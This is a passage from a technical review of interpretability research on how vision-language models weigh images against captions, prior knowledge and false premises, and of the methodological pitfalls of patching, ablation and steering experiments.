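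That control uses more heads than the main intervention, which is a strength. But random heads attend much less to the image, so rescaling their image attention changes less. Random heads matched for image attention would be a stricter test. The size of the effect also needs cautious interpretation, because Ortu and colleagues used λ = 3 when they chose how many heads to include. Setting λ to 1 blocks the image from these heads, but setting it to 3 multiplies the image weights by −2, so the heads subtract image content, which normal attention weights cannot do. This may be why Ortu and colleagues found a strong effect from intervening on the direct route from the image to the last position, while Zhang, Yadav and colleagues usually found almost none when they only blocked it.

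Ortu and colleagues argue that the image-favouring heads act specifically on conflicts between text and image, because suppressing these heads' attention to the image left accuracy on POPE unchanged. POPE is a weak test of this, since Lan and colleagues found that models barely lost accuracy on it without most of the image tokens.

### How few heads prior knowledge needs

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow and colleagues test whether such heads are necessary. They show a model a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and ask either what colour it is "here" or what colour a strawberry is "usually". Because the models often answered both questions with the colour in the picture, they keep only the objects for which a model answered both correctly, between 73 and 212 of 467.

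They patched each head at the last position, in both directions between the two questions, and selected the heads with unusually high recovery. Then they set all the selected heads to zero at the last position. As a check, they repeated the selection with the question fixed and the image switched between the normal and the recoloured object. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed to the competing colour.

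| Model | Heads selected by changing the question | Knowledge / image answers changed | Knowledge / image answers changed, heads selected by changing the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9 / 1.4 | 1.4 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4 / 2.4 | 0.5 / 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 / 7.5 | 3.8 / 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9 / 0.8 | 35.7 / 17.4 |
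| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7 / 1.7 | 25.7 / 1.8 |

The paper reports that prior knowledge depends on 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of heads. This includes heads that work against the patched answer, and removing those has much less effect. The heads responsible for the large effects make up only 1.6 to 3.8 per cent. The paper does not report results for removing random heads. The closest comparison is removing the opposing heads, which changed 0.5 to 19.2 per cent of the knowledge answers, but those groups were smaller, at 2 to 14 heads each.

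Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models answer from the image by default and need a few heads to override it with prior knowledge. The last column supports this only in part. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, heads selected by changing the image affected image answers more than knowledge answers, so image answers also depend on particular heads. The two kinds of answer still differ in how much the interventions change them, since no selection of heads changed more than 41 per cent of the image answers.

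Counting changed answers may exaggerate that difference. Suppose the log-odds score is −1 for the "usually" question and +4 for the "here" question. Copying an activation from the "here" run into the "usually" run changes the answer once recovery passes 1/5, while for the reverse copy recovery must pass 4/5. Knowledge answers would then seem easier to change even if both copies had the same recovery at every layer. In LLaVA-NeXT, copying from "here" to "usually" changed half of the answers by layer 12, and the reverse did so only at layer 31 of 32. The knowledge answers' smaller margins are unlikely to explain this whole gap, because recovery also rose earlier when the copy came from the "here" run.

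The selected heads are not specific to colour. Lietzow and colleagues turned 42 of the absurd pictures used by Ortu and colleagues into pairs of questions and repeated the search. They found most of the same heads, including all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Removing the newly selected groups changed 38 to 59 per cent of the knowledge answers and 4 to 14 per cent of the image answers. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

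Testing heads one at a time would have missed much of the effect of intervening on them as a group. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 85.5 per cent of the answers that the whole group changed could not be changed by any single head. In PaliGemma 3B, however, one head changed 58.7 per cent of the knowledge answers. Other heads can also compensate for a missing one, an effect called self-repair.

### Changing only the instruction

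In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the image and question fixed and changed only the instruction, telling the model either to consider only the image or to ignore it. A model passes an item only if it obeys both instructions. Six models passed an average of 14.7 per cent of items, too few for patching, so the researchers fine-tuned them, which raised the average to 52.7 per cent. They then copied attention outputs at the last position from the run with one instruction into the run with the other. This changed the answer in a band of at most 12 middle to upper layers, whose depth varied by model.

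They also trained a direction u, of length 1, and replaced the activation's component along it with a constant c:

new activation = activation − (activation · u) u + c u

One value of c stands for "use the image" and another for "use prior knowledge". Setting c in the original models, with no instruction in the prompt, raised the average from 14.7 to 37.7 per cent. A random direction gave 5.9 per cent, so the gain depends on the learned direction. This control does not rule out the problem Makelov and colleagues described, in which training finds a route the model does not normally use.

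### False claims in the question

A false claim in a question or a request is not text evidence in the sense of a caption, but it can also compete with the image. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, pair each image with two questions, one that presupposes an object missing from the picture and one that is neutral. The advantage of the false answer is its log-odds against the true one. For each head they calculate

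importance = advantage in the false-premise run − advantage after patching

where the patch copies that head's activation from the neutral run. If the advantage is 2.0 and patching lowers it to 1.7, the head's importance is 0.3 and it drives the model towards the false answer. A head with negative importance resists it. The researchers call this path patching, although the formula describes ordinary activation patching of one head at a time. The paper does not specify which token positions they patched.

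They averaged the importance over 256 examples and then set heads to zero while the models answered new questions. Removing between 30 and 64 driving heads reduced the rate of following the false premise in all five models:

| Model | Nothing removed (%) | Driving heads removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 | 22.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 42.9 |
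| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 | 66.1 |

Removing the same number of random heads left the rates, averaged over five seeds, close to their starting values. Removing resisting heads raised the rates. The driving heads also affected false claims about attributes and relations, although the researchers had selected these heads using only missing objects.

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that the driving effects summed to 1.51 times the resisting effects on average and were spread over more heads. The experiment's design partly explains the larger driving total. If the false premise raises the advantage of the false answer, undoing its influence head by head should lower that advantage overall, so the driving total must exceed the resisting total if the effects roughly add up. This reasoning does not explain the difference in concentration. The five strongest resisting heads accounted for 27.2 per cent of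 the resisting total, while the five strongest driving heads accounted for 14.0 per cent of the driving total.

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, found larger effects with fewer heads. They first asked models how many objects a picture contained and kept the pictures that each model counted correctly. They then asked for a description using a prompt that overstated the number, such as "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three. With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. With more objects, they accepted the false number in up to 80 or 90 per cent of cases. Their confidence in the true count was also lower for these pictures, which fits the finding of Zhang, Wang and colleagues that models rely less on a source they are less certain about.

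The researchers replaced a head's output at every position with its average over the whole prompt, which removes the differences between tokens. They did this to the three most effective heads in Qwen2-VL and the ten most effective in each of the other two models. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

| Answers (%) | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Janus-Pro-7B |
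|---|---|---|---|
| False number, no ablation | 42.6 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| False number, random heads | 37.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| False number, selected heads | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| True number, no ablation | 45.7 | 37.7 | 30.5 |
| True number, random heads | 48.5 | 39.0 | 34.0 |
| True number, selected heads | 77.8 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

General damage to the models cannot explain this, because they gave more true answers and their accuracy on the plain counting question fell by no more than a point. Ablating the same heads also made the models less likely to accept a wrong colour named in the prompt. Acceptance fell from 99 to 5 per cent in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80 to 20 per cent in Qwen2-VL and from 85 to 45 per cent in Janus-Pro. Ablating more heads can correct fewer errors. In Qwen2-VL, the share corrected fell from 67 per cent with three heads to 3 per cent with ten.

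LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but the same base language model, Qwen2. The same two heads, L0H3 and L0H6, are the most effective in both models, and the models share five of their top ten. The tendency to copy from the prompt therefore probably comes from the language model. This supports Deng and colleagues' suspicion that a preference for text originates in text-only training, at least for this kind of copying.

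L0H3 and L0H6 are in the first layer, whereas Lietzow and colleagues found their heads mainly in the second half of the network. The positions at which each team intervened may explain much of the difference. A head in the first layer can alter how the model processes the number "4" where it appears in the prompt, long before that information reaches the last position. Rudman and colleagues could detect this effect because they ablated heads at every position, but an intervention at the last position alone would mostly miss it.

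### Why the last token matters in some studies and not in others

Several of these studies changed many answers by intervening only at the last position, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed almost none there. This may be because their runs differed in the image, while runs in other studies differed in the question or instruction.

If the two runs differ only in the question or instruction, a patch at the last position can change which source the model uses. The receiving run still has both colours available, one in the picture and one in its prior knowledge. If the images differ, the receiving run keeps its own image, and later layers can undo a patch made in a middle layer.

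This does not fully explain the clash, because last-token patching does not always fail with swapped images. Lietzow and colleagues patched the last position layer by layer as part of their check with a fixed question.

| Study | What differs between the runs | Where the last position was patched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Image | Around one layer, 36 to 71 per cent of the way through | 0 to 1 per cent of answers changed |
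| Lietzow and colleagues | Question | Every layer | Most recovery within 7 to 16 layers, starting 52 to 76 per cent of the way through |
| Lietzow and colleagues, check | Image | Every layer | Most recovery in the same range of layers |
| Li, Li and colleagues | Instruction | Attention outputs, across layers | Answers changed in a band of middle to upper layers |

The choice of layer therefore explains more of the clash than the choice of what to vary. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched around the crossover layer, which came only 38 per cent of the way through LLaVA-1.5-7B. The ranges in the table overlap because they cover different models. Even where they overlap, the range of 52 to 76 per cent marks only where most of the recovery begins. A patch at the start of that range may change the score without changing the answer, so a count of changed answers would miss the patch's effect.

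The meaning of a successful patch still depends on how the two runs differ. When Lietzow and colleagues changed the question, only a few late heads wrote the answer's colour directly into the last position. Some of the other selected heads instead shifted attention between image and text. A patch between two questions can therefore carry a request to use one source, while a late patch between two images probably carries the colour itself. However, 61 per cent of the heads selected by changing the image were also selected by changing the question.

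A direct test would be to patch the last position at every layer in the models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used, once with a changed image and once with a changed question, and report both the scores and the answers.

### Heads and prompts on the same examples

Ortu and colleagues connect attention heads to parts of the prompt most directly. They zeroed out the image tokens that received the most attention from the image-favouring heads. In LLaVA-NeXT, ablating 10 to 30 per cent of the image tokens this way greatly increased the share of knowledge-based answers, which levelled off at around 80 per cent. Ablating the same number of random tokens had little effect, and ablating tokens chosen by a gradient-based method had a smaller effect than ablating those chosen using the heads. On these prompts, the heads' attention therefore showed which parts of the picture affected the answer.

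The router head and the learned direction are also consistent with two findings about instructions, although these come from different prompts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the words naming the requested source were decisive, and Li, Wang and colleagues found that moving the instructions could reverse an order effect. Nobody has tested whether moving an instruction changes what the head or the direction does.

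Models also use evidence in text more easily than evidence in images at both levels of study. Li, Li and colleagues replaced each image with a sentence stating its unusual fact. When told to follow the evidence, the original models followed the sentence 73.9 per cent of the time and the image 45.7 per cent. When told to ignore it, they ignored the sentence and the image almost equally often, at 69.5 and 68.9 per cent. This fits Barua and colleagues' finding that passages supply stronger evidence than images.

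The specific heads match less well across studies. None of the three heads that Hua, Yun and Pavlick amplified in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is among the 29 that Lietzow and colleagues classified in the same model. Choosing between an image and a caption may involve different heads from choosing between an image and prior knowledge. The studies also selected heads by different methods, which could produce different lists even if the mechanism were the same.

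The largest gap concerns captions. Only one of these head studies, by Hua, Yun and Pavlick, sets an image against a caption. Its prompts always give the image first, then the caption, then the question, so the "caption promotion" head may favour whichever source is closer to the question. The prompts also label the sources "Image:" and "Caption:", so the head may respond to the label instead of the content. Amplifying L13H26 again with the sources in the opposite order, and then with the labels swapped, would test both possibilities.

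## What these interventions can and cannot show about mechanisms

Suppose a researcher overwrites the image tokens of a conflict prompt and the model switches to the caption's answer. The switch alone doesn't show that the model reads the image at those positions, carries that information to the last position and weighs it against the caption there. Overwriting the tokens may have disturbed the model in a general way, or pushed it into a state that no normal prompt produces. The model may also use other parts even though overwriting them had no effect. A quite different mechanism could give the same scores.

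Much of the evidence on these problems comes from text-only language models and very small networks, where researchers can test many more combinations. The reasoning also applies to vision-language models, but the measured rates may differ.

### Two models with the same scores

Take two invented models that give identical log-odds scores:

| What the prompt contains | Score of both models |
|---|---|
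| Question, image and passage | −1 |
| Question and image | +2 |
| Question and passage | −3 |
| Question only | 0 |

The contributions add up, since 2 − 3 = −1. In model A, the last position reads the image and passage tokens directly and adds their contributions. In model B, the question tokens read the image in an early layer and store its contribution. The last position then reads only text positions, which carry +2 from the image and −3 from the passage.

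Removing the image takes both models to −3, and removing the passage takes both to +2. If blur halves the image's contribution, both score −2. No prompt ablation can tell the models apart, because they respond identically to every prompt. Attention blocking can, because it acts on the route between positions:

| Blocked route | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| From the image to the text positions before the last | −1 | −3 |
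| From the image to the last position | −3 | −1 |
| Both routes | −3 | −3 |

The second and third rows are both needed. A model that sent half of the image's contribution by each route would score −2 in both rows. A model that sent a full copy by each route and used whichever arrived would score −1 in both rows, and only blocking the two routes together would show that it used the image.

Strengthening the last position's attention to the image would make model A favour the image more, but would do nothing in model B. The LLaVA models that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues examined looked more like model B, because image content mostly reached the last position through the question.

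Real networks can allow many more than two explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In this network they found 85 circuits, which are subsets of the units and connections that still give every correct answer when the rest are removed. The units in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 different ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations of how the network computes XOR.

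They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under patching. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. Causal tests inside the network therefore don't guarantee a single explanation either.

There were far fewer distinct algorithms than explanations, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different units. The number of circuit readings grew with the network, from a median of 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger and learn many more tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would dominate.

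### When removing a part changes nothing

Suppose the photograph shows sky on both sides of a tower, and either patch is enough for the model to register "blue". The image contributes +2 as long as at least one patch remains. Overwriting either patch alone leaves the score at −1, while overwriting both lowers it to −3.

Testing the patches separately would show no effect. Overwriting random tokens would have no effect either, so the sky would look as unimportant as any other part of the picture. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, gives the usual interpretation of a patch that changes nothing, that the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". In this example, the information was encoded both elsewhere and in the tested place.

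Restoring one patch after overwriting both would reveal that patch's effect, as with the logic gates described earlier. Overwriting parts in groups also works, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. The 576 image tokens of LLaVA 1.5 form 165,600 pairs, so experimenters need a reason to choose particular groups. Neo et al. and Schaumlöffel et al., for example, grouped the tokens on an object and ablated them together.

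A model can also compensate for damage with components that contribute little in a normal run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model causes another layer to compensate for part of the lost effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so might encourage a model to develop backups.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for individual attention heads, using a million tokens of text for Pythia-1B. It compared what a head adds directly to the logit with how far the logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 1.0 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.4, other components have supplied the missing 0.6. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, although it was incomplete and varied across tokens. A head can therefore add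 a lot to the logit even if ablating it has little effect.

### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

Removal and restoration disagree because a part's effect depends on the state of everything else. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact expression for the disagreement:

removal effect = restoration effect + interaction

The removal effect is the fall in the score when the experimenter replaces one part in an otherwise intact run. The restoration effect is the rise when the experimenter puts that part back into a run where everything has changed. Applied to the left patch of sky, the formula gives opposite results depending on whether one patch is enough or the model needs both:

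| | Either patch is enough | Both patches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both patches | −1 | −1 |
| Score with the left patch only | −1 | −3 |
| Score with the right patch only | −1 | −3 |
| Score with neither | −3 | −3 |
| Removal effect of the left patch | 0 | 2 |
| Restoration effect of the left patch | 2 | 0 |
| Interaction | −2 | +2 |

A negative interaction suggests that one part backs up the other, and a positive one suggests that the parts work only together. A study that reports only the removal effect or only the restoration effect can miss a part completely, and neither effect is the true importance of the left patch.

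A well-known case is indirect object identification in GPT-2. The prompt says that Mary and John went to a shop and ends just before naming the person John hands some milk to, so the model has to continue with "Mary". Some heads copy the name to the last position. Backup heads do little while those heads are working, but take over when an experimenter ablates them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that a negative interaction lowers the backup heads' removal scores. But ranking heads by restoration alone misses others, such as those that detect the repeated name, because they matter only when further heads are also active.

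The two measures can rank heads very differently. On a task where the paired prompts differed in one word, singular or plural, their rank correlation was 0.996 (1 would be perfect agreement). With more substantial changes to the names in GPT-2's task it was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium only 0.15. An upper limit on the interaction helps to explain this:

|interaction| ≤ change in the part × change in the rest × maximum curvature

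The changes are distances between activations in the two runs, and curvature measures how far the score's response departs from a straight line. If a more similar pair of prompts halves both changes and the curvature stays the same, the limit falls to a quarter of its previous value. This is another reason to change "gray" to "blue" in a caption instead of deleting the caption or the image.

The effects of heads within a group don't simply add up. In GPT-2 small, patching all 144 heads lowered the score for the correct name by 3.68, whereas patching only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. Something similar may explain why Rudman and colleagues corrected fewer errors in Qwen2-VL with ten heads than with three. Whole sources seem to interact much less. Barua and colleagues predicted the score hardly any better when they let the effect of the image depend on the strength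 of the passage. A simple sum can therefore describe how the two sources combine even if the heads that process them interact strongly.

Some searches add a numerical error of their own. Patching every component separately is slow, so researchers often estimate each effect from a gradient, a shortcut called attribution patching:

estimated effect = slope of the score × change in the activation

This estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly with the activation. If the score were a² and *a* rose from 1 to 3, the true change would be 8, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate would be 4. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost unrelated. Adding a term for the whole network's curvature, which supplies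 the missing 4 in the example, reduced the error by up to 82 per cent when they applied it in several small steps. Without such a correction, the shortlist may omit a head that has a clear effect under exact patching.

An accurately measured effect also doesn't show where a behaviour originates, since a head may matter because it collects or amplifies a signal from earlier layers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, therefore copied weights instead of activations. They took a base language model and a version trained to follow instructions, gave both the same input, and copied one component's weights from the trained version into the base model. They then measured how much of the trained version's internal response to instructions this reproduced in the base model. The signal's likely sources were in shallow layers. Heads in the middle layers collected and routed it, and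 later components turned it into output.

The late heads that Lietzow and colleagues found may likewise only implement a choice between image and prior knowledge that training created elsewhere in the model. The first-layer heads that LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share are better candidates for where such a choice originates, since both models inherited them from the same language model.

### States that normal prompts never produce

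Interventions can also create activations that never occur in normal use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant and colleagues show how easily this happens when an experimenter copies only some coordinates of an activation. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

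In tests on real models, three common methods all moved activations further from the natural distribution than sampling differences would explain. The methods were adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into simpler features), and patching a trained subspace. Copying a whole vector avoids mixing coordinates, because the model produced that vector itself, but the vector may still be unusual in combination with the activations around it.

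Such a shift is harmless if it does not affect what later layers compute. For example, if a weight matrix W maps the added vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the next step receives the same input as before. The shift is harmful if it activates a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs. In one worked example, a small network has a hidden unit that is zero for every natural input of classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B activation turns this unit on, which alone changes the answer to A. The intervention gives the expected answer, but through a unit that natural class A inputs never activate.

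This example bears on the earlier experiment in which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered models towards the image by adding the average difference between altered and normal images. The gain in accuracy shows that this difference can steer some answers, but not that the models normally compute the answer along the same path.

Whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim being made. An engineer who wants the model to follow the image may not care which mechanism produces the answer, as long as it works reliably. But a control method still needs testing on varied prompts, because Grant and colleagues show that a shift with no visible effect in one context can change the answer in another.

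They left open how to recognise the harmful cases, and Liu and Chen used their planted routes to test possible methods in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). By switching the planted routes off, they could tell which successful interventions depended on them. On the task of choosing between "he" and "she", they could not reliably detect these cases by measuring how far the activations at the place of intervention were from natural ones. Two such measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. If anything, the activations were closer to natural ones when an intervention succeeded through the wrong route than when it succeeded genuinely. This may be because a small change in activation can alter the answer through a planted route, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

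Their alternative looks at what happens after the intervention:

1. Record the range of each later feed-forward unit in normal runs that give the same answer.
2. Repeat the intervention, but hold every unit within its recorded range.
3. Measure how much of the advantage of the chosen answer disappears, relative to a typical advantage in a normal run.

If the advantage falls from 3.0 to 0.5 and 2.5 is typical, the result is 2.5/2.5 = 1, which means the decision relied heavily on abnormal activity. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted route drove individual units outside their normal range. It was much weaker when each unit stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with natural ones helped in some of those cases, but no method was reliable in all of them.

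In unmodified models, no successful patch of a whole vector depended mainly on out-of-range units. This is reassuring for the many studies that copy whole vectors, but the test misses most wrong routes that don't involve such units. In models with planted routes, it detected 80 to 94 per cent of the patches that succeeded by the wrong route when out-of-range units were involved, and at most 2.6 per cent when they were not. It also checks only feed-forward units at the last position. In a vision-language model, image content reaches the text positions through attention, so the test could miss an abnormal route between image and text positions.

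### The dispute over illusory directions

Researchers disagree about whether some successful interventions should be called "illusions". Makelov and colleagues use the term for trained directions that change the answer through a normally inactive component, as the diagonal does in the earlier two-number example.

They demonstrated the problem in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They trained a direction in a feed-forward module that earlier work had found unimportant. That module has 3,072 internal units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity cannot affect anything later. To check a direction, they removed the part in those ineffective dimensions and patched along the remainder. For comparison, they did the same with a direction trained on the vector that passes between layers. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference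 for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the average preference reversed.

| What they patched | Reduction (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Trained direction in it | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Trained direction between layers | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

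The direction between layers passes the check, but the one in the feed-forward module mostly fails it. Makelov and colleagues argue that intervening on the feed-forward direction created a signal rather than revealing an existing one. Otherwise, the module would have to hold two representations of the name's position that normally cancel out. Their results suggest the same would have to be true of many modules, which they consider implausible.

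Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. They see these cases as facts about distributed representations, since natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, and a faithful direction may overlap with that variation. Their main example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and computes

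output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Makelov and colleagues regard h₃ as the faithful direction and the sum of h₁ and h₂ as illusory. Copying the value along either direction from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the ineffective part of the h₃ direction, the output was only 1.8, so the faithful direction seemed to fail this check.

That result depends on how the patch scales what remains of the direction after the ineffective part is removed. Wu and colleagues used the remainder at its own length of 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction with a vector of length 1. With the remainder rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 again and h₃ passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because this network has only one output and both remainders point the same way, so the toy example supports neither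 side. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden values exchanges their roles.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to the real experiment. The trained direction changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. A large percentage reduction in preference can mean little if the preference was small to begin with. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that halves the preference is important even if it changes few answers alone. GPT-2 started with an average preference of about 33 to 1, so halving the log-odds was a real change.

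In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only reproduce the other prompt's answer, and probably would not work for other facts. This is a fair criticism of that experiment, and multimodal studies should avoid the same problem by training a direction on many conflicts and testing it on new ones.

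Experiments with planted routes have since supported part of each position. Liu and Chen found that training often leads to an abnormal route when an easy one exists, as Makelov and colleagues feared. Their test found few such cases in unmodified models, apart from some in Qwen2.5-7B, which fits Wu and colleagues' doubts about how common the problem is. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an explanation is for. A direction that changes new answers as intended is useful for control whatever its route, but to claim that it explains normal operation, researchers must also show that the model uses it without intervention.

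### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Searching for a direction limits the experimenter to straight lines in activation space. More flexible mappings can find information that a network stores in a more complicated form, but they can also appear to reveal an algorithm that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak conditions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it.

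To test an alignment, the researcher chooses an algorithm with an intermediate step, such as "decide which source the question names". A trained, reversible mapping converts the network's activation into new coordinates, some of which are assigned to that step. The researcher replaces the values of those coordinates with values from another run, converts the result back into an activation and runs the rest of the network. The score is the percentage of runs that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

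If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the inputs from their activations, compute the predicted answer, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the mapping performed.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They trained a flexible mapping on Pythia models with random weights, using the task with two names. The mapping scored 100 per cent on new examples, although the models could not do the task. Small trained models that had failed to learn the task could also be aligned with the algorithm. A linear mapping came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters.

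The proof shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that a researcher can find it from limited data. For one algorithm on a simpler task, every trained mapping stayed at about 50 per cent. The theorem also doesn't apply if the researcher allows only linear mappings, although that restriction means assuming that the network stores the information linearly.

An untrained network is therefore a useful control. If the same mapping scores as well on the untrained network, the score is not evidence of what the model learned in training. A flexible mapping could align one network with both of the invented models above, one that adds the sources at the last position and another that first moves the image into the question.

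### What a random-token control can rule out

Many experiments with conflict prompts rely on random-token controls, which control well for general disturbance. But in the two invented models, comparing image tokens with random tokens gives the same result in both, so the comparison gives no information about which route a model uses.

Comparing against random tokens doesn't solve the problem of redundancy either. If either of two patches of sky is enough to support the model's answer, overwriting just one has no more effect than overwriting random tokens. Adding more random seeds only makes this false negative look more certain.

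A random control does not show which part of a word's meaning the model used. Replacing "gray" with "Tuesday" removes the particular colour, but it also leaves the caption without a colour and makes the sentence odd. Replacing "gray" with "green" changes only the particular colour. If the model's answer then changes from "gray" to "green", the model takes the colour from that word. Changing the object in the caption while keeping "gray" would test whether the answer also depends on which object the colour describes.

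The table sets out what each design supports when its controls succeed.

| Design | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one source | The answer depends on that source being in the prompt | Whether its content or the change in the prompt's form matters |
| Overwriting a target and random tokens | The target has an effect beyond general disturbance | Redundancy, the route and the property that matters |
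| Replacing a word or object with a matched alternative | The answer depends on the property that differs | Where the model processes that property |
| Removing and restoring parts, alone and in groups | The parts are necessary, sufficient or interchangeable | The route from those parts to the answer |
| Swapping the sources with the instructions fixed | The order of the sources affects the preference | Whether distance or access to the other source is responsible |
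| Removing or swapping labels | The model uses labels to tell the sources apart | Whether a label also carries evidence |
| Patching positions between matched prompts | At that layer, those positions hold information that can change the answer | Other copies, and anything the two prompts share |
| Blocking attention between positions | The answer depends on that route | Backup routes, and damage from the blocking itself |
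| Ablating selected heads and matched random heads | The selected heads contribute to the behaviour | Self-repair, and where the signal originates |
| Patching or adding a trained direction, tested on new prompts | The direction can control the answer | Whether the model uses it without intervention |
| Aligning an algorithm with a trained and an untrained network | Training produced a structure that fits the algorithm under that type of mapping | Other algorithms that fit equally well |
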